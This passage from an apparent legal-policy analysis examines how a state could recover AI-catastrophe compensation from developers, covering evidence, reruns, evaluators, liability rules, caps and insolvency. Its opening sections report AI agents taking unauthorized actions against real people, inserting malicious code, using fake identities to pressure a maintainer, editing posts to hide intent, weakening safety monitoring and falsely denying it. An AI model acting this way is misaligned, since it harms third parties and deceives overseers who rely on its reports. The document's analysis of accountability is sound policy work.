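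The clearest record of an attack is the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

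AISI could tell which model took each action because it had run the agents itself and kept the records. Someone who saw only the public traces might have blamed the wrong model. One agent left behind accounts that later agents used, and when someone challenged the agent behind the malicious code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. An agent's own description of events is no more reliable. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, and that one of them falsely denied it.

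### What the developer knew, and when

The state has to prove what people at the company knew or should have known. The model's beliefs matter only indirectly and are hard to establish. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought the internet was simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. A state that settled its claim based on the developer's first explanation might recover too little, even if the developer was honest.

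Companies' own publications can help prove what they knew. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed incidents to a failure of operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both tendencies before. Had the incidents caused a catastrophe, the state would have quoted that admission. Anthropic could have answered that its pre-release tests had given no warning of behavior this severe. Because the company knew about the tendencies but not their severity, the state would have had a better case for negligence than for recklessness.

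The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's internal monitoring, the limitations of the report's analysis and the company's review of models before internal use. An honest list of limitations makes it harder for a developer to claim later that a danger was unforeseeable. But, as with safety frameworks, developers will write down less if every admission counts as proof of fault. Courts should ask whether the developer responded reasonably to what it had written.

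Dates are often the strongest evidence. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by August 12, which was 54 days after it happened, but the company did not tell Services Australia for another 29 days. The state would have a strong claim for late notice over those 29 days, but for the earlier 54 it would have to prove that OpenAI should have found the breach sooner.

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes Anthony Albanese calling the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI responded that it had notified the organizations and was providing technical information. If the delay had increased the losses, a court would have had to decide how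 much of the increase came from OpenAI's 83-day delay and how much from the government's nine-day delay.

American officials have since demanded faster reports. According to Eastland, a White House task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

### Rerunning the model

Investigators can rerun an AI model from the moment before it went wrong, changing one thing at a time to see what would have prevented the failure. They have no comparable way to check whether another test would have prevented an oil well blowout.

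Anthropic did this with its own incidents. Clues that an attack was unauthorized made the model Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. AISI separately studied its July test and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

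Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have worked. The cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. A state needs findings like this last one, because they connect a specific, ordinary precaution to the loss.

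Reruns can also provide numbers. Suppose the model attacks in a share *a₀* of reruns without the safeguard and *a₁* with it. If the safeguard never causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the chance that it would have prevented this one is:

*(a₀ − a₁) / a₀*

In the worked example, the general risk figures imply a 50 percent chance that the safeguard would have prevented the attack, and the state needs more than 50 percent. Reruns of the actual attack could settle the matter. If the agent attacks in 40 of 100 reruns without the safeguard and 10 of 100 with it, the chance is 75 percent and the state wins on this point. If the agent still attacks in 25 of 100 with the safeguard, the chance is 37.5 percent and the state loses on this point.

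A court should be careful with such figures. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real but continued in most reruns, so a single rerun proves little. Models may also behave differently in a reconstruction. When Anthropic tested two newer models on a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. Each side could also choose a starting point for the reruns that favors its case. The judge could reduce this risk by appointing a neutral expert and having both sides agree on the procedure before anyone sees results.

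American federal courts do not let a claimant use safety improvements made after the attack to prove that the defendant had been negligent. The claimant can use them to show that the precautions were possible, but only if the defendant disputes that.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators can give the state a record made before the catastrophe by people with less reason to defend the developer. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the company's report far from adequate for ruling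 out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

After a catastrophe, that review would help show that the developer had been warned. However, the review was based on a single document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

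Evaluators now have wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

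Redaction can remove most of the evidence a court would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions were important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds in July. If a catastrophe followed, a dispute like that could become central to deciding what the developer should have known.

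These agreements limit what evaluators publish, but they would not normally stop a judge from ordering evaluators to hand over their full notes in confidence. However, developers may show less to an evaluator who could become the state's best witness. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to give evaluators a minimum level of access as a condition of the public backstop.

### Records and the burden of proof

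Existing American rules on lost evidence help only to a limited extent. A party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them through carelessness, a federal court can order measures to offset the harm to its opponent, but the court can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before it suspects an attack, has probably not broken these rules.

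California's highest court took a more useful approach in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Monitoring an AI agent can likewise stop an attack or record how it happened, so a developer that did not monitor its agent should not benefit from the missing record.

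Some proposals go further and would presume that a harmful system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes these proposals and argues that claimants are at a persistent disadvantage because AI systems are opaque and many companies are involved. That argument is weaker when the claimant is a state, which can hire experts and wait for disclosure. But even a state can't recover a record that no longer exists, so a presumption that applies only when records are missing is easier to justify than a general one.

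The presumption has to take account of the developer's incentives. Under the graduated scale, the state collects $5.7 billion from a negligent developer and $15 billion from a reckless one. If missing logs proved only negligence, a developer whose logs would show recklessness could save $9.3 billion by deleting them. A statute could deal with this as follows:

> **Records and proof.** (1) A developer must keep a working copy of each model version, its safety tests and release decisions, and a log of its agents' actions on other people's systems, for three years after the model's last use. (2) After a covered event, the State's experts may confidentially inspect these records and rerun the model. (3) If the developer fails to produce a required record, the court must presume that the developer was negligent, unless the developer proves otherwise. (4) If the developer deliberately destroyed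 or withheld the record, the court must presume that it was reckless. (5) If the developer negligently omitted a precaution that would have reduced the risk, the court must presume that the precaution would have prevented the loss, unless the developer proves otherwise.

Keeping the log described in paragraph 1 has drawbacks. Some customers pay for a promise that the developer will not store their data, and a large archive is a target for thieves. Limiting the log to the AI's actions on other people's systems would leave out most private conversations.

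### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already enacted such rules in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. The directive applies through national laws from December 9, 2026, and products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence includes millions of lines of logs.

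Article 10 contains the presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

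Suppose a hospital patient is injured when an AI agent shuts down the ward's equipment. She shows that the hospital used the developer's agent and that its log records the shutdown command. The developer refuses a court order to produce its escape tests, so the court presumes a defect. The developer then has to prove that the agent was safe or that something else caused the injury.

Article 5 also covers claims acquired by subrogation, so a European state that had compensated the patient could use the same presumptions. The state could not recover most of the $38 billion this way. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to individuals' property and data, but not property or data used only for business, or a company's lost sales. It also applies only to products put on the market or into service in the EU. An internal agent in an American laboratory, like the one that broke into the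 Medicare portal, would probably fall outside it.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect, but not to prove fault. Under a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, a court would have presumed that a defendant who refused to disclose evidence had breached its duty of care. That would suit pay-and-recover better. The EU never adopted the proposal, but a legislature could still copy the rule.

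### When several parties are to blame

An attack can have several causes. For example, one person might remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy. A malicious user might then download the altered model and use it to attack through the systems of a business that had ignored warnings about its own AI agent.

The 2026 tests were also mixed cases. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs its misconfigured instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution when it had one. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes these conditions, but the company still called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In Anthropic's own incidents, an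 outside partner had built the tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures differed but had in common that "they weren't being monitored."

Whether each defendant owes only its own share of the damages or the whole amount can matter more than the exact percentages of fault. Suppose a court assigns 70 percent of the fault to a malicious user with no money, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to a deployer that can pay $3 billion, and the statute allows full recovery for negligence. If each owes only its own share of the $38 billion, the developer pays $7.6 billion and the deployer $3 billion, leaving taxpayers with $27.4 billion. Under joint liability, each owes the whole amount and pays what it can, so the developer pays $15 billion, the deployer $3 billion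 and taxpayers $20 billion.

Joint liability makes a developer with a fifth of the fault pay nearly 40 percent of the bill. That is harsh, but otherwise taxpayers, who were not at fault, would bear the user's share. Joint liability is harder to justify for a small deployer, which could go bankrupt despite having only a tenth of the fault. A statute could make developers jointly liable and limit smaller deployers' liability to their own shares. The EU directive makes all liable companies jointly liable, and it does not reduce their liability when an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

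Joint liability works badly with the graduated scale if the court reduces the developer's share twice, once under the scale and again because others were also at fault. If a negligent developer owes $5.7 billion under the scale and the court awards only a fifth of that, the state collects about $1.1 billion. The statute should make the scale's percentage final and let the developer seek contributions from the others.

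Each kind of contributor needs a slightly different rule:

- *Malicious users.* Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the loss. A statute should rule that out when the developer's mistake was making that crime easy.
- *People who modify open-weight models.* The EU directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it as the manufacturer. Most individual modifiers have little money, so the state would also examine whether the original developer had tested how easily others could remove its safeguards.
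- *Careless victims.* They need no share of the fault in court, because the compensation office has already taken their carelessness into account.
- *The government itself.* If official testers were 30 percent at fault, the state's claim would fall from $38 billion to $26.6 billion, still more than the developer could pay.

### A safety investigation or a court case

After an American air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes to prevent the next one. Federal law bars the use of any part of the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use the investigators' factual records. An AI catastrophe needs something similar, because other developers may be running agents with the same weakness and can't wait years for a verdict.

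Staff may also speak more openly to investigators who are not building a case against their employer. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. It might not have agreed if METR had been preparing a $38 billion claim against it.

The main argument for a single investigation is that few people outside the laboratories can analyze these models, and two teams would compete for those experts. The public would also find it strange if official investigators blamed the developer but the court could not consider their findings.

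Still, keeping those findings out of court may be worthwhile. Suppose it cuts the state's chance of collecting $15 billion from 70 to 65 percent. Taxpayers lose an expected $750 million, but the developer's creditors and shareholders keep that money, so it is not lost to society. If franker testimony also reduces the chance of a second $40 billion attack by one percentage point, it prevents $400 million of expected damage. These figures leave out the weaker deterrent to developers, and nobody knows how much franker the testimony would be.

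The best arrangement is probably two investigations, one by a safety team and one by the state's lawyers. Both would get the logs, test results and model copies. The safety team's staff interviews and conclusions could not be used in court, but the state's lawyers could question the same employees under oath. Giving a document to the safety team must not be enough to protect it, or the developer could hide its worst records by handing them over.

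A developer may also try to keep its own investigation secret by commissioning it through lawyers. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of a lawsuit. An AI statute could apply that rule to every developer by requiring a factual incident report within a fixed time and giving the state access to it, regardless of who commissioned it.

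## Setting the amount and collecting it

After a court finds the developer at fault, it must decide how much the developer owes. The state must then collect that amount from a company that the catastrophe may have ruined. In the worked example, the state collects $15 billion of a $38 billion claim if it enforces the claim immediately.

### How large the claim should be

The simplest claim is for the full $38 billion the state paid. The graduated scale reduces it to $5.7 billion for negligence and $11.4 billion for gross negligence. The developer could pay either sum, so interest, costs and deductions affect what the state receives. They matter much less to a $38 billion claim, which exceeds what the developer can pay.

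If the state wins its case five years after paying the victims, 4 percent simple interest raises a negligent developer's debt from $5.7 billion to $6.84 billion. If the statute gave the state no interest, the developer could invest the money at the same rate during the lawsuit and keep the $1.14 billion it earned. The statutory rate should at least match what the state pays to borrow.

The statute should also list the costs the state can add. The U.S. Coast Guard's *About Spill Response Funding* explains that companies responsible for oil spills usually pay for the whole cleanup, including federal responders' salaries, but typically not for discovering the spill or for the first assessment of whether to act. An AI scheme could likewise charge the developer for containing the agent and processing claims, but not for deciding whether the attack was a covered event.

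A developer that has paid fees for the public backstop will want them credited against any recovery claim. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity, under which developers would pay a fee for each training run based on experts' estimates of the risk. If the fee covers the full expected loss, a later recovery claim charges the developer twice for the same risk.

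In the worked example, a fee equal to the state's expected payment is $380 million with the safeguard and $760 million without it. A developer that paid $380 million and then left out the safeguard without disclosing it paid only for the smaller risk, so it deserves no credit against the state's claim. A developer that disclosed the missing safeguard and paid $760 million has a better argument for credit, and the statute could deduct the extra $380 million from the claim.

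### What a cap costs

A cap limits the state's recovery regardless of how much it paid. Lenders like caps because they can allow for a possible $5 billion claim when they price a loan, but an unlimited claim could take everything the borrower owns. The graduated scale protects them only partly, because if a catastrophe cost the state $400 billion, 15 percent would be $60 billion.

A cap can also keep the developer in business. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that a failing developer might be the company best placed to prevent further harm, and that its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous owners. After the attack in the worked example, the developer's engineers might be the only people who know how to stop the remaining copies of the agent.

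The drawback is weaker deterrence. Suppose the state can recover up to *K*, which is no more than the $15 billion it can collect. With a negligence trigger and accurate courts, the most the developer will pay for the safeguard is:

*p₀(R + K) − p₁R*

| Cap on recovery | State collects | Taxpayers bear | Most the developer will pay for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $37 billion | $40 million |
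| $4 billion | $4 billion | $34 billion | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $28 billion | $220 million |
| No cap | $15 billion | $23 billion | $320 million |

If the developer's liability is capped below $4 billion, the $100 million safeguard costs the developer more than it can expect to save in liability. If courts find negligence 70 percent of the time without the safeguard and 20 percent of the time with it, the cap has to be at least $6.7 billion to make the safeguard worth buying. The caps in French and British space law are mostly well under $100 million and would give the developer almost no incentive to buy it.

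A fixed cap also becomes less meaningful as developers grow. Friedman suggests that other developers could start contributing at some percentage of the responsible company's capacity to pay. A legislature could use the same measure to cap recourse. At 60 percent, the developer in the worked example would owe at most $9 billion. Such a cap adjusts to the company's size, but it rewards a developer for making itself look poorer. The cap should not protect a reckless developer, whatever the formula.

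### How a rich developer comes to have only $15 billion

On the day before an attack, a developer can look as though it could easily pay $38 billion. The figures below are invented and assume that the developer has already paid its $2 billion retention from other funds.

| Resource | Value before the attack | Left for unsecured creditors | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $9 billion | $6 billion | The developer spends $3 billion on containing the agent and paying staff |
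| Chips and data centers it owns | $20 billion | $4 billion | Prices fall by 30 percent, and lenders with a pledge over the equipment take $10 billion |
| Chips it leases | $30 billion | $0 | They belong to a cloud company |
| Models and software | $80 billion | $3 billion | Few buyers want the model that carried out the attack |
| Shares in other companies | $4 billion | $2 billion | Their prices fall too |
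| Total | $143 billion | $15 billion | |

A developer's stock-market value depends mostly on expected earnings, which may disappear if customers leave or a regulator orders the company to withdraw its model. A company can also keep its patents or model weights in an affiliate that the court did not find liable. Courts can reverse some transfers made to escape creditors, but they are less likely to help if the affiliate owned the assets all along.

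Some developers are much better able to pay than others. The forecaster Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Much of that revenue goes to cloud suppliers and staff, so it is a poor measure of what a creditor could collect. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune. It could probably pay $38 billion by borrowing or by postponing some of that spending.

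The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed even Alphabet's free cash flow below zero, meaning that the company was spending more than its business brought in. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. If one of them failed, its landlords and energy suppliers would compete with the state for its assets.

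An AI catastrophe could lower every developer's share price at once, and the state might then have to sell chips and shares when few people wanted to buy them. Share prices can fall sharply even without a catastrophe. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent as investors worried about the cost of AI and how developers were financing it. The PHLX index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November.

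### Who gets paid first

The state may compete with victims for the developer's money. Suppose the legislature caps public money at $20 billion, as in the scheme described earlier. Victims receive $22 billion, including the developer's retention, and have $18 billion of unpaid losses. If they have valid legal claims for those losses, the statute has to divide the developer's remaining $15 billion between them and the state.

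| Ranking | Victims collect | State collects | Victims' total per dollar of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State first | $0 | $15 billion | 55 cents |
| Equal ranking | $7.1 billion | $7.9 billion | 73 cents |
| Victims first | $15 billion | $0 | 92.5 cents |

Victims should rank ahead of the government in collecting from the developer. The developer pays the same amount either way, so the ranking does not change its incentives, and taxpayers can spread the loss more easily than a victim such as a hospital can. American insurance law has a similar rule: an insurer often cannot recover through subrogation until its customer has been fully compensated. An independent statutory claim would not automatically include that rule, so the legislature should write it in.

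A federal statute seems to give the government an advantage over other creditors. Under govinfo's text of *Priority of Government claims*, the United States must be paid first when an insolvent debtor voluntarily assigns its property, commits an act of bankruptcy, or is absent and has its property seized. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Tax and You Shall Receive* explains that this rule overrides inconsistent state law. An administrator who pays other creditors first can become personally liable to the government.

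But the rule does not apply in a case under the federal Bankruptcy Code, and a large American developer would probably end up in one. Procedurally Taxing's *Debts Owed by Insolvent Taxpayers to the IRS* adds that the statute does not create a lien, a right over particular property. In bankruptcy, lenders generally take the value of any property pledged to secure their loans. Certain debts, such as some wages and taxes, come next. A claim to recover compensation is not a tax, so without a special rule the state would probably share what remains with ordinary creditors.

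Suppose the state claims $38 billion and the developer's unsecured lenders and cloud suppliers claim $12 billion. If all the claims rank equally, the state gets 76 percent of the developer's $15 billion in assets, or $11.4 billion. If the lenders and suppliers had taken security over those assets before the attack, the state would get only $3 billion. If Congress gave the state's claim first priority, the state would get the full $15 billion, but lenders would charge more or demand security.

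As a condition of the backstop, the state could also require security, such as a registered pledge over some of the developer's chips and a guarantee from the developer's parent company. It has to do this in advance, because a bankruptcy court can cancel security that an insolvent company gives an existing creditor shortly before filing.

Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A statute could require a developer to pay the state's claim before any debts it owes to major shareholders, since they would have profited if the developer's risk-taking had succeeded. Applying the same rule to every chip supplier would mostly make computing more expensive.

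### Can the developer insure the claim?

A $5 billion insurance policy would raise the amount the state could collect from $15 billion to $20 billion. Insurers might also inspect the developer's safety work. But an insured developer might worry less about being negligent.

If courts are accurate and find negligence only when the safeguard is missing, a policy covering the first $5 billion of the state's claim has an expected cost to the insurer of $100 million for a developer without the safeguard and nothing for a developer with it. An insurer that can check for the safeguard will charge developers without it $100 million more, which preserves their incentive to adopt it. If the insurer cannot check, it will charge every developer the same premium, and the part of the claim it covers will no longer encourage care.

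California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering losses that a customer caused willfully, though they can cover negligence. This protects deterrence, but whoever needs the money can't get it from the insurer. British motor insurance offers a better model. An insurer following it could pay the state and then recover the money from a developer that had acted willfully.

Friedman would have other frontier developers pay what the responsible company cannot, with shares based on how risky each company was. This could move much of the $23 billion from taxpayers to the industry and give developers a reason to watch one another. As with the shared layer of nuclear coverage under Price-Anderson, the catastrophe might leave some contributors short of cash.

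### Oil spills: small recoveries under a low cap

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and compensates victims, then bills the company responsible. According to GAO's *Improvements Needed in NPFC Internal Controls*, a 2015 report by Congress's auditor, the fund paid $360 million, billed $272 million and collected $39 million in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, excluding the Deepwater Horizon spill. It therefore collected only 11 percent of what it paid in those years, though some of that money came from older bills and some of the new bills may have been paid later.

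The auditors found little wrong with the billing of large payments. They examined $201 million of these payments that companies had not fully reimbursed and concluded that the fund would probably never recover $158 million, because either the company had reached its liability limit or nobody knew who had spilled the oil.

A cap on liability can lead the government to reimburse the company. In 2004 the cargo ship Selendang Ayu ran aground in Alaska, and its owner paid $149 million for cleanup and damage. The owner had not been grossly negligent, so the law limited its liability to $24 million. The owner asked the government fund to reimburse the other $125 million and received $88 million.

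The tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River the same year. Its owner's liability was capped at $45.5 million, but the fund had paid about $210 million by September 2013, and GAO expected no further reimbursement from the owner. The government also sued companies in the CITGO group, which had chartered the ship and promised it a safe berth. The Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2020. A state should keep its claims against other companies even after the main company reaches its liability cap.

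The fund can keep operating despite low recoveries because a tax on oil supplied about 60 percent of its revenue in those three years. The money it recovers goes back into the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*. An AI scheme with low recoveries would need a similar tax or a regular contribution from the budget.

Deepwater Horizon shows that a large company can repay a great deal. BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months, but the company still had oil fields to sell and a business that kept earning. In 2015 it agreed to settle federal and state claims for more than $18 billion, to be paid over up to 18 years.

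### Dépakine: a solvent company that contests every bill

French experience shows that money can be hard to collect even from a company that has plenty. Dépakine, Sanofi's brand of the epilepsy drug valproate, can cause birth defects and developmental disorders when taken during pregnancy. ONIAM, the French compensation office for medical accidents, runs a scheme close to pay-and-recover for affected families.

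A panel of experts decides who was responsible. The company or doctor it names then has a month to offer compensation. If no offer comes, the family can ask ONIAM to pay, and ONIAM bills whoever the panel named.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dépakine : Sanofi refuse d'indemniser les victimes* (2019) reported that Sanofi had refused to contribute. The company said it had been open with the health authorities about the risks and blamed the state. In 2022 the French Senate reported that Sanofi was contesting in court every bill it was sent.

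According to ONIAM's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the office had paid Dépakine victims €122.7 million by the end of 2025. Some of that was on behalf of the French state, which the experts often held partly responsible. ONIAM had issued bills for €95 million. Challenges covered 559 compensation files, but courts had decided only one on the merits. That ruling canceled two bills, and ONIAM appealed.

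A challenge suspends collection until the court decides, so the company has good reason to bring one. A victim who sued Sanofi directly won a ruling in September 2024 that the company had failed to give adequate information about the drug's risks, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dépakine : Sanofi condamné à indemniser une victime lanceuse d'alerte*.

ONIAM recovers a larger share of its bills outside the Dépakine scheme. Across all its schemes, it billed €310.8 million from 2018 to 2025 and recovered €138.5 million, or 45 percent. If it had collected nothing on the Dépakine bills, its recovery rate on the rest would be about 64 percent. The rate is also higher for older bills. ONIAM has recovered 73 percent of what it billed in 2018, but only 18 percent of what it billed in 2024.

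An AI statute should not let the developer postpone payment until every appeal is over. But requiring a deposit of billions before any court has considered the case would be harsh, especially if the state's accusation is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer pay, or provide security, after the first judgment. If the developer wins on appeal, the state returns the money with interest.

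### Fukushima: keeping the company alive to repay

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan chose to preserve the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owed victims compensation regardless of fault and without limit. Bankruptcy was unattractive partly because TEPCO's bondholders would have been paid before the victims.

Parliament instead passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011). The government gives bonds to a public corporation, which cashes them and gives the money to TEPCO to pay victims. Nuclear operators make regular contributions to the corporation, and TEPCO pays an additional amount that depends on its finances. The state recovers its money over time without having to prove fault, but customers of other power companies help pay for TEPCO's accident.

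By April 2026 the corporation had given TEPCO about ¥11.48 trillion, roughly $70 billion, according to Japan IR (2026), an investor information site. Japan IR also reports that TEPCO, in its January business plan, estimated that compensation would eventually total ¥13.67 trillion.

Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November that the state would finish recovering the money it gave TEPCO for compensation in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026). The state expects to recover part of the money by selling its TEPCO shares, and if the share price stays where it is, recovery will take another 15 years. TEPCO pays no interest on the grants, so at a discount rate of 2 percent, money repaid after 38 years is worth less than half its original value.

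Cleaning up the plant competes with repayment for TEPCO's money. The Nation Thailand's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* reported that the company sets aside about ¥260 billion a year for the cleanup. TEPCO lost ¥857.6 billion in one quarter of 2025 after recording new cleanup costs. *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reported a warning from Japan's audit office that the work could cost considerably more than planned. In December, the headline *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) described a possible sale, which could bring in money sooner but leave TEPCO with a smaller share of future profits.

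TEPCO could keep operating because people still needed electricity and its power grid, but an AI developer's customers may be able to switch to a competitor within days. Japan's approach is therefore more promising for a developer with a large existing business, such as Alphabet, than for one that depends on a single discredited AI model.

### Fifteen billion dollars now or $38 billion over twenty years

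In the worked example, the state could seize the developer's assets and collect $15 billion, or let it keep operating and accept $1.9 billion at the end of each year for twenty years. The payments would total $38 billion, but they are worth $25.8 billion today at a 4 percent discount rate, a plausible cost of government borrowing.

| Choice | Total payments | Value today at 4 percent | Taxpayers' remaining loss in today's money |
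|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate enforcement | $15 billion | $15 billion | $23 billion |
| Twenty annual payments | $38 billion | $25.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Developer fails after eight payments and leaves nothing | $15.2 billion | $12.8 billion | $25.2 billion |

Waiting is better only if the developer is likely to survive. If it has the same chance of failing each year and leaves nothing when it fails, the state breaks even by waiting when that chance is about 6 percent. At 8 percent, the expected value of the payments falls to about $13.3 billion, less than the state could collect immediately.

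These payments include no interest. Repaying the full $38 billion with 4 percent interest would require about $2.8 billion a year. A negligent developer that owed $5.7 billion under the graduated scale could pay about $420 million a year and would be much more likely to survive.

The state could reduce its risk by taking security over the company's assets and stopping dividends until the debt is paid. It could also take shares, so that taxpayers benefit if the company recovers. In 2012 Japan's public corporation took a majority of TEPCO's voting rights. Shares in an AI developer may not bring the same control. Fortune reported that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public described a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control.

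The following terms would fit the earlier recourse clause:

> **Amount and payment.** (1) Interest runs from each payment by the Fund, at the State's borrowing rate. (2) The State may not recover more than [the cap], unless the developer was reckless or committed willful misconduct. (3) Valid claims for unpaid losses rank ahead of the State's claim. (4) After a first judgment for the State, the developer must pay or provide security, even if it appeals. (5) A developer covered by the backstop must give the State a registered pledge over [specified assets] and a guarantee from its parent company. (6) The State may accept payment over up to twenty years, with interest, if an independent valuer finds that this is likely to recover more than immediate enforcement. The developer may not pay dividends or buy back shares until it has paid the debt.

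## Whether the state will sue, and how much deterrence remains

The state recovers nothing from a developer it never sues, however strong its claim and however much the developer could pay. So a developer deciding whether to pay for a precaution will consider how likely a future government is to sue.

### Why a government might not sue

After the attack in the worked example, the developer's models may still be running in tax offices, hospitals and the military. A minister who approves a $38 billion claim could bankrupt a supplier that the government would need a year to replace. If the company is one of a few frontier developers, defense officials will warn that the suit helps foreign competitors. Local politicians will worry about jobs.

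Officials may also be reluctant to sue if a government laboratory tested the model and raised no objection, because a trial would publicize the laboratory's mistake. The developer's lawyers would question the people who ran the tests, and those people may work for the same department that decides whether to sue.

A settlement avoids most of this. Suppose the state has a 70 percent chance of winning the $15 billion it can collect, so its claim is worth $10.5 billion before legal costs. The developer offers $3 billion. If the minister accepts, she can announce the payment this year, whereas a trial might end after she has left office, and the public may never learn what the claim was worth.

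### Fujitsu and the Post Office

Britain has spent years asking Fujitsu, a Japanese company, to contribute to compensation that the government has already paid. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office used Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, which had faults that made money appear to be missing from branches. The system led to the wrongful convictions of more than 900 Post Office workers, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*.

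Post Office Horizon victims had received about £1.666 billion by the end of July 2026, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). By late October, the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87 percent of claims had been settled (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026).

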